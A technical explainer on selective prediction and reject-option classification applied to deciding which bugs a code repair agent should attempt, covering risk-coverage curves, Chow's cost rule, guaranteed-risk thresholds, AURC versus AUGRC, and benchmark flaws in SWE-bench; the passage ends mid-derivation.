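# Selective prediction for code repair agents: using risk and coverage to decide which bugs to attempt

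## Background: declining to answer, and agents that repair bugs

Selective prediction, also called prediction with a reject option, lets a machine learning model decline cases it would probably get wrong. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which has to answer every case, a selective classifier must be judged by both the share of cases it accepts and its error rate on those cases. The technique was about sixty years old when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. One of the paper's motivating examples was a self-driving car that alerts the human driver to take over when its network cannot handle a situation.

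Software teams face a similar choice when deciding which bugs to give a repair agent. A repair agent is a language model with tools that reads a bug report, explores and edits the code, runs tests and submits a proposed code change, called a patch. These agents fix many bugs but fail on many others. A failed attempt uses computing time, and an engineer may have to read the patch before rejecting it.

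A team might have 200 open bugs but only enough reviewers for 50 patches a week. If the agent attempts all of them, the reviewers will spend much of their week on patches that do not work. The team would do better to give the agent only the bugs it is likely to fix, if someone can identify them before the agent starts.

### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps a case x to an answer. The gate g, which they call the selection function, maps the same case to 1 or 0. When g(x) = 1 the pair returns f(x), and when g(x) = 0 it abstains. Two quantities then describe the pair:

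coverage: φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(f, g)

Here y is the true answer, E is the average over the distribution of cases, and ℓ is a loss, which in the simplest setting is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a finite set of cases, both formulas reduce to counting. Suppose the gate accepts 50 of the team's 200 bugs and the agent fails on 10 of them. Coverage is 50/200, or 25%, and selective risk is 10/50, or 20%. The selective risk excludes the 150 declined bugs, even those the agent would have fixed. Low selective risk is therefore easy to reach if the gate doesn't also need high coverage. A gate that accepts one trivial bug and declines the other 199 has a selective risk of about zero, but it is useless.

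Most gates work by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, accepting a case when the score is at least that high. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient raises coverage step by step, and a plot of selective risk against coverage along the way is the risk-coverage curve. (Where on the curve to operate is a separate decision, which depends on costs or on a target.)

We can work out a curve for five cases by hand. Suppose the outcomes, ordered from the most to the least confident case, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

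| Cases accepted | Outcome of the last one added | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The risk falls between the third case and the fourth, so a risk-coverage curve need not climb steadily. This curve ends at 2/5 whatever score is used, because the gate accepts every case at full coverage. The remaining 3/5 is the base rate, the share of cases that succeed when nothing is declined. A perfect score would have put the three right answers first and produced risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5. A random order would give an expected risk of 2/5 at every level of coverage, so declining cases would not lower the expected risk.

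Declining to answer can greatly reduce the error rate in image recognition. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With a gate that accepted 79% of the test images, the error rate on those fell to 0.9%. The improvement depends heavily on how the network's confidence is measured. On the larger ImageNet collection, they compared two measures at 60% coverage. The error rate was 10% when they used the network's highest output value, and more than 20% when they used a measure based on randomly switching off parts of the network.

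### Ranking cases and assigning them probabilities

A confidence score can be good in two ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The five cases above contain three successes and two failures, which make six success-failure pairs. The score orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

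A score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the cases given a 70% chance of success, about 70% succeed.

A score can rank bugs well without being well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated without ranking them well. Suppose an agent attempts ten bugs and fixes five. A score that assigns 0.9 to the five fixed bugs and 0.8 to the other five has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.85 separates the two groups. It is badly calibrated, though, because the bugs at 0.8 never succeed. A score that assigns 0.5 to all ten bugs is perfectly calibrated, because half of them succeed, but its AUROC is 0.5 and a gate built on it can only accept all ten or none.

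Scores affect a risk-coverage curve only through how they rank the cases. Squaring calibrated scores would ruin their calibration but leave the curve unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point about neural networks, whose outputs look like probabilities but may not be. They require a confidence function only to rank cases coherently. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved more generally that a score is sufficient for building an optimal gate if it preserves the order of the cases by expected risk.

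Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability. A team might attempt any bug with at least a 70% chance of success, or forecast how many of next month's bugs the agent will fix. With the perfectly ranked score above, the 70% rule would accept all ten bugs, and half the attempts would fail.

### How a repair agent works

A repair agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that carries out the model's commands. The program can be very simple. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a test of whether agents can find and fix bugs unaided, used mini-SWE-agent, which just lets the model type commands into a terminal.

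Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a typical set-up. The model receives the bug report, a copy of the code repository, a list of tools and a budget of tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. It takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the output, and chooses the next action. An agent usually searches for the relevant code, writes a small test that reproduces the failure, changes the code, runs the tests again and submits a patch. If it exceeds the budget before then, it has to submit its work as it stands.

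One complete execution of this kind is called an attempt, or run. A language model's output is normally partly random, so two attempts at the same bug can involve different steps and have different outcomes. For a given agent, each bug therefore has a success probability π, the chance that a single attempt fixes it.

Results are harder to report when an agent attempts each bug more than once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a bug passes the deciding tests. If the attempts are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − π)^k, where π is the chance that a single attempt passes. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a benchmark called Senior SWE-Bench, reports pass@1, pass@3 and a stricter measure, pass^3, which counts a bug only if all three trials solve it. For a bug with π = 0.5 and independent attempts, the three values are 50%, 87.5% and 12.5%, so readers need to know which measure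 a report uses.

In an early industrial study, *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs from Google's internal tracker. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. At least one patch passed the tests for 73% of the bugs reported by automated tools and 25.6% of those reported by people. Because these are pass@20 figures, they overstate what a team would get from a single attempt. A patch can also pass the tests without being correct. On manual inspection, at least one patch was equivalent to the engineers' own fix for 43% of the tool-reported bugs and 17.9% of the human-reported ones.

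### How benchmarks decide whether a bug is fixed

The most widely used tests of repair agents are based on SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), it pairs 2,294 real GitHub issues with the code as it stood before the fix. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose developers have already written a fix and tests for each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified's scoring rule. Each task has some tests that fail on the original code and pass once the issue is correctly fixed. It also has regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that nothing else has broken. The model can't see any of these tests, and it succeeds only if they all pass after its patch is applied.

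SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. SWE-bench Pro is a later, harder benchmark based on the same principle, with 1,865 tasks, some of them from commercial codebases. Its public part contains 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit.

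### How well current agents do

According to *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026), a study of what makes repair tasks difficult, reported solve rates on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

One problem was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The 59.4% is for tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, which could still account for most of the gap between 80.9% and a perfect score.

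The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identifier.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026. Pass rates on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

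These faults affect gates as well as model rankings. A researcher who fits a gate to the recorded outcomes will count some correct patches as failures, and the gate may then learn to decline bugs whose tests are bad. These cases are hard to identify from published data because, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without labels for individual tasks.

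Top scores are lower on newer benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks chosen for their difficulty to current models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to be statistically significant. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. The same two models lead with 45.5% and 42.8% on *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) tested agents on private company code, and the best agent resolved 38.8%, though on only ten tasks.

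A team would have to measure the base rate for its own bugs on a sample of its backlog, because none of these figures is the rate it should expect there. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and *FrontierCode 2.0* award partial credit, include tasks other than bug fixing, and were meant to be hard.

An overall rate also doesn't show how much bugs differ, and a gate depends on those differences. *BenchChecker* (2026) groups one leading agent's results on SWE-bench Verified by how long a human engineer would need for the fix. The agent solved 394 of the 500 tasks overall. It solved 169 of the 194 that would take a person under 15 minutes, 205 of the 261 that would take 15 minutes to an hour, 19 of the 42 that would take one to four hours, and one of the three that would take longer.

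Those counts give a crude risk-coverage curve, with the time estimate as the score. Accepting every task gives a selective risk of 21.2%. Declining tasks estimated to take over an hour keeps 91% of the tasks and lowers the risk to 17.8%. Accepting only tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes lowers the risk to 12.9% but cuts coverage to 38.8%. The score's AUROC is 0.64, only slightly better than chance. Of the agent's 106 failures, 81 were on tasks estimated to take a person an hour or less.

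## How a classifier with a reject option chooses its threshold

A confidence score ranks cases, but choosing which ones to decline also requires a threshold, which can't be determined from the score alone. Someone has to decide how bad an error is compared with a declined case, or how many of either they will accept.

### Chow's rule

The oldest solution, from Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), assigns a cost to the consequences of each decision and looks for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and misread some of them because of worn print or noise in the device.

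Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs d. If the classifier's answer has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Accepting is at least as cheap as declining when

1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d.

Under Chow's rule, the gate accepts a case when p, the probability that the classifier's prediction is correct, exceeds 1 − d, where d is the loss for declining and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. With d = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. Accepting a case with p = 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 for declining, so the gate should accept it. Accepting a case with p = 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.4, so the gate should decline it.

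The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If correcting a misread form takes a clerk ten minutes and typing the form by hand takes three, then d is 0.3. When correct answers also have a cost, and C_c, C_e and C_r are the costs of a correct answer, an error and a rejection, the same comparison gives a threshold of (C_e − C_r) / (C_e − C_c). If the clerk also spends a minute checking every form the machine reads, the three costs become 1, 11 and 3 minutes, and the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

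With a rejection cost of 0.2, the rule only requires checking whether p is above 0.8, so it doesn't need an exact value of p for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at this cost it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

In practice, p, the probability that the classifier is correct, is an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, a classifier might report 0.8 for many cases in two classes but be right 80% of the time in one class and 60% in the other. If the loss from rejecting a case is d = 0.3, the rule accepts all of them, even though accepting a case from the weaker class has an expected loss of 0.4. No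 single threshold can separate the two groups because they have the same score, so the paper proposes a different threshold for each class.

Estimates are especially doubtful for cases unlike the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), calls rejecting these cases novelty rejection. It distinguishes this from ambiguity rejection, which is for cases where the model can't recover the right answer from the features it has, for instance because two classes overlap. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, and it can accept an unfamiliar case if the model is confident about it.

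The survey also distinguishes gates by their position. A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output to decide, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's gates do when they use a network's highest output value. A separated rejector filters cases before the predictor runs, which saves money when the predictor is expensive but gives the gate less information. A gate that declines a bug before an agent has attempted it is a separated rejector.

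### Setting a coverage or a risk instead of a cost

Costs can be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting costs for the errors and handovers of a car's autopilot. Two other formulations don't require a rejection cost.

The bounded-coverage model sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. Chow considered a version of this in 1957, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. The team that can review patches for only 50 of its 200 bugs has this kind of problem, with a required coverage of 25%. The bounded-improvement model sets a maximum selective risk and maximises coverage. It suits a team whose reviewers will tolerate at most one bad patch in five.

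Franc and colleagues proved that the cost model and the two constrained models all have the same form of optimal rule. The predictor gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. The gate accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and declines cases above it. It may have to accept or decline at random when the expected loss is exactly at the threshold.

The threshold on expected loss is d in the cost model, but in the constrained models it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that 40 of 100 cases have a 10% chance of error and the other 60 have a 30% chance.

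- With a required coverage of 70%, the best gate accepts the 40 safer cases and a random half of the others. It expects 4 + 9 = 13 errors in 70 cases, a selective risk of 18.6%.
- With a permitted risk of 20%, the best gate accepts the 40 safer cases and 40 of the others. It expects 4 + 12 = 16 errors in 80 cases, which is exactly 20%.
- With a rejection cost of 0.2, the best gate accepts only the 40 safer cases. Its selective risk is 10%.

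A permitted risk of 20% and a rejection cost of 0.2 therefore give very different thresholds. The permitted risk is an average over all accepted cases, so safe cases can offset riskier ones. The rejection cost applies to each case separately.

### A threshold with a guaranteed risk

The example above gave the true error rates, but a team normally has only a sample of labelled cases (cases with known outcomes). A threshold with a 20% error rate on the sample may have a higher error rate on future cases, partly by chance and partly because the team chose it for doing well on that sample.

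Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR) to allow for this. It takes a trained predictor, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a target risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee will fail. It assumes that the labelled cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
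2. Use the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk from n and e.
4. If b is below r*, try a more lenient threshold. Otherwise, try a stricter one. Each trial halves the range that remains.
5. After log₂ m trials, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

The bound in step 3 is the solution b of

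Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors among n accepted cases if the true risk were b. The solution is therefore the risk at which so good a result would have a probability of only δ, and any higher risk would make the result even less likely. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

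The formula works because accepted cases behave like tosses of a biased coin, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains. At a fixed threshold, each labelled case is declined, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong, and each of these outcomes has a fixed probability. Given the number of accepted cases, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the selective risk.

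If no accepted case fails, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Certifying a risk below 20% then takes 14 accepted cases, since 0.8^14 is 0.044 while 0.8^13 is 0.055. Certifying a risk below 10% takes 29. The required number of cases rises quickly if some of them fail.

| Failures among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed for a risk below 20% | Accepted cases needed for a risk below 10% |
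|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |

These figures are for a single threshold fixed in advance, and they count only accepted cases. If the gate accepts a quarter of all cases, a team needs about 56 labelled cases to get 14 accepted ones.

A small sample needs a wide safety margin. With 10 failures among 50 accepted bugs, the observed risk is 20%, but the 95% upper bound is about 32%. For the team to certify a risk below 20% from 50 accepted bugs, there could be at most five failures.

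Searching for a threshold makes the requirement stricter, because each threshold tried is another chance to pass by luck. SGR compensates by dividing δ by the number of trials. With 100 labelled cases there are seven trials, so δ is about 0.007 for each. Certifying a risk below 20% then requires 23 accepted cases without a failure, and certifying a risk below 10% requires 47.

Suppose a team runs this search with a target risk of 20%. The first threshold accepts 50 of the 100 cases, and three of them fail, which is the most the stricter bound allows. The search therefore moves to a more lenient threshold that accepts 75. If 12 of those fail, the observed risk is only 16%, but the bound is well above 20%. The next threshold accepts 62, and the search continues this way until it has tested seven thresholds.

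Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check the result. They set δ to 0.001 and tried targets from 1% to 6%. The error rate on the second set stayed below the bound every time. In five of the six runs it was higher than on the images used to choose the threshold, so the bound's margin above that first error rate was useful. At the 6% target, the gate accepted 98% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 5.7% of those accepted.

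The returned bound can miss the target, so users have to check it. The authors warn that it can miss by a wide margin when the score orders the cases badly. The correction for searching also has a problem. It counts the thresholds that the search visits, but those depend on the outcomes in the sample. A strict correction of this type would count every threshold that the search might have visited.

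*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) deals with this explicitly and gives two valid designs. In one, the team fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any outcomes and divides δ by the length of the list. With ten candidates, certification then requires 24 or 51 accepted cases with no failures. In the other, the team chooses a threshold on one labelled set and certifies it on another. This reduces the requirement to 14 or 29 cases, but the team also has to label the set used to choose the threshold.

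*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that meeting the target on the sample proves little without such a precaution. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) calculates a separate bound for every candidate threshold and keeps the passing threshold with the highest coverage. It therefore claims no finite-sample guarantee and instead checks the chosen threshold on held-out data.

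Even a valid guarantee covers only the average risk over all accepted cases, so one group can have a much higher risk, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out. If 90% of accepted cases fail 10% of the time and the other 10% fail 60% of the time, the overall risk is 15%, which meets a 20% target. The guarantee also no longer holds when future cases come from a different distribution, such as another codebase.

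### Comparing scores across all thresholds

A team that has settled on a coverage can compare two confidence scores by their selective risk at that coverage. Researchers who develop scores usually want a comparison that doesn't depend on one threshold. The most common measure is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. With N cases sorted from most to least confident, it is

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N,

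where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident cases. Lower is better. For the earlier five cases (right, right, wrong, right, wrong), AURC is 0.197. A perfect ranking would give 0.13, and a random one would give 0.40 on average. Some papers report the excess over a perfect ranking, here 0.067, under the name e-AURC.

Published values depend on the convention. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the plain average. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, measures the area beneath them and divides by the width of the range. That gives 0.196 on the five cases, or 0.157 without the division. The differences shrink in large samples, but they matter when a test set has only a few dozen cases.

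Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Selective risk is the failure rate among cases the gate has already accepted. They argue that it is the right quantity at one chosen threshold but the wrong one to average over all thresholds, because the average gives too much weight to high-confidence failures. If R_k is the selective risk over the k most confident cases, a failure ranked first makes R_1 equal to 1 and adds 1/2 to R_2, 1/3 to R_3 and so on, while a failure ranked last of N affects only R_N.

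Their alternative, the generalised risk, divides the number of accepted failures by the number of all cases instead of accepted cases. Averaging it over the coverage levels gives AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. On the five cases, the generalised risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so AUGRC is 0.16. This means that, averaged over thresholds, 16% of all cases would be undetected failures.

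A comparison of four possible orders of three right answers and two wrong ones shows the effect of the weighting.

| Outcomes, from most to least confident | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1.00 | 0.130 | 0.12 |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.83 | 0.197 | 0.16 |
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.24 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 0.33 | 0.413 | 0.28 |

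The last order ranks successes above failures less often than the third, yet it has a better AURC because the third puts a failure first. AUGRC, like AUROC, rates the third order as better. Traub and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that a measure improve when the ranking improves and accuracy stays the same.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the exact weight of each failure in AURC for a very large sample. The weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with confidence no higher than that of the failure. A failure at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, more than six times as much. In AUGRC, the second failure would count only about twice as much as the first.

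AUGRC also has a simple relation to AUROC and the base rate a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2.

This formula is for large samples. It gives 0.12 on the five cases, compared with 0.16 from direct averaging, but the gap of (1 − a)/(2N) disappears as N grows. The quantity isn't entirely new, because Franc and colleagues had already proposed a training loss called SELE that equals 0.16 on the same five cases. They intended it as an easier-to-optimise approximation to AURC.

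The choice of measure affects published comparisons. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the three best scores changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the system with the better AURC had lower accuracy and a worse ranking than its rival. A handful of the rival's 446 failures had very high confidence, and these accounted for most of the harm to its AURC. Many of the images that caused such failures were ambiguous or mislabelled.

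That finding matters for code repair because faulty tests can mark a correct patch as a failure. A good score might rank such a bug near the top, and AURC would then penalise the score heavily for an error in the benchmark.

The emphasis on confident failures can still be appropriate for a team that will accept only its most promising 10% of cases, since it cares mostly about failures in that range. But that team would learn more from the selective risk at 10% coverage than from either area. Both areas also ignore how serious each failure is if they count every failure as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even when one system's errors are much more serious.

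### When a ranking is enough and when a gate needs probabilities

Calibrating a score usually changes these curves very little. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a gate's accuracy falls below a perfect ranking's at the same coverage. On the five cases, the shortfall at 60% coverage is one third, because a perfect ranking would accept three right answers and the actual one accepts two. At 80% coverage there is no shortfall.

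Researchers trace the shortfall to randomness in the outcomes, a weak predictor, ranking errors, small samples, and other factors, including distribution shift. Most common calibration methods barely change the ranking of cases, and in the experiments one such method improved calibration but not the ranking. A gate with a poor risk-coverage curve therefore needs a more informative score.

A team does not need calibrated probabilities if it has labelled cases like the ones it will face. It can try every threshold on those cases and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. The following table does this for the five cases, with a penalty of 1 for each accepted failure and d for each declined case.

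| Cases accepted | Average cost with d = 0.3 | Average cost with d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The gate with the lowest loss accepts two cases when d is 0.3 and four when d is 0.6, though five cases are too few for a reliable choice. The calculation uses only the order of the cases and their outcomes, so scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same result. A team with a permitted risk can choose its threshold the same way, with the safety margin described above. Meeting a required coverage is easier, because the team can find the threshold that accepts 25% of its bugs without knowing any outcomes.

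A team that sets the threshold directly from its costs also needs calibrated scores. If d = 0.3 and cases scored 0.75 succeed only 55% of the time, the gate accepts them at an expected cost of 0.45 each, although declining would cost 0.3. This can happen even when the score ranks cases well. *ShiftGuard* therefore reports calibration and ranking separately. One of its calibration measures sorts cases into 15 bins by stated probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency.

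For one fixed cost, the score only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. Calibration over the whole range matters when costs vary from case to case. A team might set d at 0.6 for bugs that block a release and at 0.2 for cosmetic ones, which gives thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 under Chow's rule. A calibrated score works for both, and for any other cost the team later adopts. If the score only ranked cases, the team would have to tune a threshold for each kind of bug, using enough labelled cases of that kind.

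## What changes when the prediction is an attempted repair

Most terms in selective classification have an obvious counterpart in bug repair, but some behave differently enough there to change how a team should build or test a gate.

| Selective classification | Bug repair | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Case x | A bug, with its report and repository | Well, though the gate may see only the report |
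| Predictor f | A repair agent | Partly: a run is expensive and its result varies |
| Answer f(x) | A patch | Partly: no patch exists when the gate decides |
| True answer y | A correct fix | Poorly: many different fixes can be correct, and tests have to stand in for them |
| Probability p that the answer is right | Bug success probability π | Well, for a single attempt |
| Loss ℓ | Cost of a failed attempt | Partly: computing, review and wrong patches have separate costs |
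| Coverage | Share of bugs attempted | Well |
| Selective risk | Share of attempted bugs that the agent fails to fix | Well, if the tests are right |

### Deciding before a patch exists

Repair attempts take a lot of computing time. Rejecting bugs saves that time only if it is done by a separated rejector, which decides before the agent runs.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind at Google. It uses a bug's title, description and metadata, but not the code. Giving the gate the code might have required making it an agent, which would have reduced the savings.

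The alternative, patch validation, is to run the agent on every bug and then judge the finished patches. This is closer to the classical gate because there is an answer to examine. It can reduce the reviewers' work, but the team still pays for every run.

### An outcome that varies from run to run

A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same image, so its answer for that image is either right or wrong. A repair agent, however, can fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that solved one task from Django, a Python web framework, in nine of ten runs and another Django task in only one of ten.

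Across five collections of repeated runs, 22% to 41% of agent-task pairs had both successes and failures. These shares depend on how many times each agent tried each task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability π, the probability of seeing both outcomes in n attempts is 1 − π^n − (1 − π)^n. For a bug with π = 0.9, that is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten.

A gate on bugs therefore has to estimate π, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The optimal rule from the previous section still applies, because it compares a case's expected loss with a threshold, and the expected loss of one attempt is 1 − π if a failure counts as 1. But ranking every success above every failure is no longer a realistic standard, because even a gate with the exact value of π for every bug could not achieve it.

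Suppose a team has ten bugs. Two have a π of 0.9, two have 0.5 and six have 0.05. A gate with access to these values accepts the bugs from highest π to lowest.

| Bugs accepted | Coverage | Expected fixes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two at 0.9 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Also the two at 0.5 | 40% | 2.8 | 0.30 |
| Also the six at 0.05 | 100% | 3.1 | 0.69 |

This gate is perfectly calibrated and ranks bugs as well as possible, yet one in ten of its safest attempts will fail. This risk is irreducible because no better score could remove it. On a large backlog with the same mix of bugs, the gate's AUROC would be about 0.90. A real gate with an AUROC of 0.85 on that backlog would therefore be only about 0.05 below the best achievable result, even though it is 0.15 below 1.

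A real gate also has to estimate π from the information available. Suppose the reports on the two easiest bugs look just like the reports on two of the hardest. The best estimate for all four is then their average π, 0.475. The gate therefore ranks the two bugs at 0.5 first, and its selective risk at 20% coverage rises from 0.10 to 0.50. More informative reports could reduce this part of the risk.

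Random outcomes also make small evaluations unreliable. The true risk at 20% coverage is 10%, but if the agent attempts each of the ten bugs once, the measured risk will be 0% with probability 81% and 50% with probability 18%.

A researcher can estimate each bug's π by running the agent many times and taking the share of successes. With 20 runs, the standard error at π = 0.5 is about 0.11, and a bug with π = 0.05 has a 36% chance of not being fixed in any run. Repeated runs do not replace a larger sample of bugs, because guarantees such as SGR assume independent cases, and 20 runs on each of ten bugs are not 200 independent cases. For example, if every π were 0 or 1, the 20 runs would give no more information than one. The guarantee still works with a single run per bug, because each bug then contributes one independent outcome.

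### When an attempt is worth its cost

Chow's rule needs a cost for each outcome. In bug repair, the team pays for the run whatever happens, a reviewer has to read the patch, and a wrong patch can do further harm if the reviewer misses the error. Let c be the cost of a run, r the cost of a review, h the average harm of a wrong patch and V the value of a fix. If declining a bug costs nothing, the expected gain from one attempt is

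πV − (1 − π)h − c − r.

This is positive when

π > (c + r + h) / (V + h).

With a run cost of 5, a review cost of 10, a harm of 20 and a fix worth 100, the threshold is 35/120, or 0.29. The harm is an average over all wrong patches, including those the reviewer catches.

In the ten-bug example, attempting a bug has an expected gain of 73 at π = 0.9 and 25 at π = 0.5, and an expected loss of 29 at π = 0.05. The total expected gain is 196 for attempting the four bugs above the threshold, 146 for attempting only the two easiest, and 22 for attempting all ten. The best gate therefore has a selective risk of 0.30, although a stricter gate that attempts only the two easiest bugs would have a risk of 0.10.

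Cheaper runs hardly change this threshold. Cutting the run cost from 5 to 1 lowers it only from 0.29 to 0.26, because review and harm account for 30 of the 35 in the numerator. An automatic check that decides which patches go to a reviewer can make a much larger difference. If it passes a share s of right patches and a share w of wrong ones, the rule becomes

π > (c + w(r + h)) / (s(V − r) + w(r + h)).

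| Patches that reviewers read | Threshold with a run cost of 5 | Threshold with a run cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Those passing a check with s = 0.9 and w = 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Those passing a perfect check | 0.056 | 0.011 |

With a perfect check and a run cost of 1, even the bugs at π = 0.05 are worth attempting, so a gate would decline none of these ten. A gate is most useful when wrong patches are hard to detect automatically or runs are expensive.

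The threshold also varies with the value of the fix. With the original costs and no check, it is 0.07 for a bug worth 500 and 0.58 for a bug worth 40. The team should attempt the first at π = 0.1 and decline the second at π = 0.5, so ranking bugs by π alone would put them in the wrong order. Cambronero and colleagues left the value of fixes, and the costs of bugs and reviews, to future work.

### One attempt or many

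A team can also run the agent several times on the same bug. If the team knows π, has a perfect check and stops at the first correct patch, it faces the same choice before each attempt. The threshold therefore stays at 5/90, or 0.056, however many attempts the team allows.

If it instead runs all k attempts regardless, the rule is

(1 − (1 − π)^k)(V − r) > kc.

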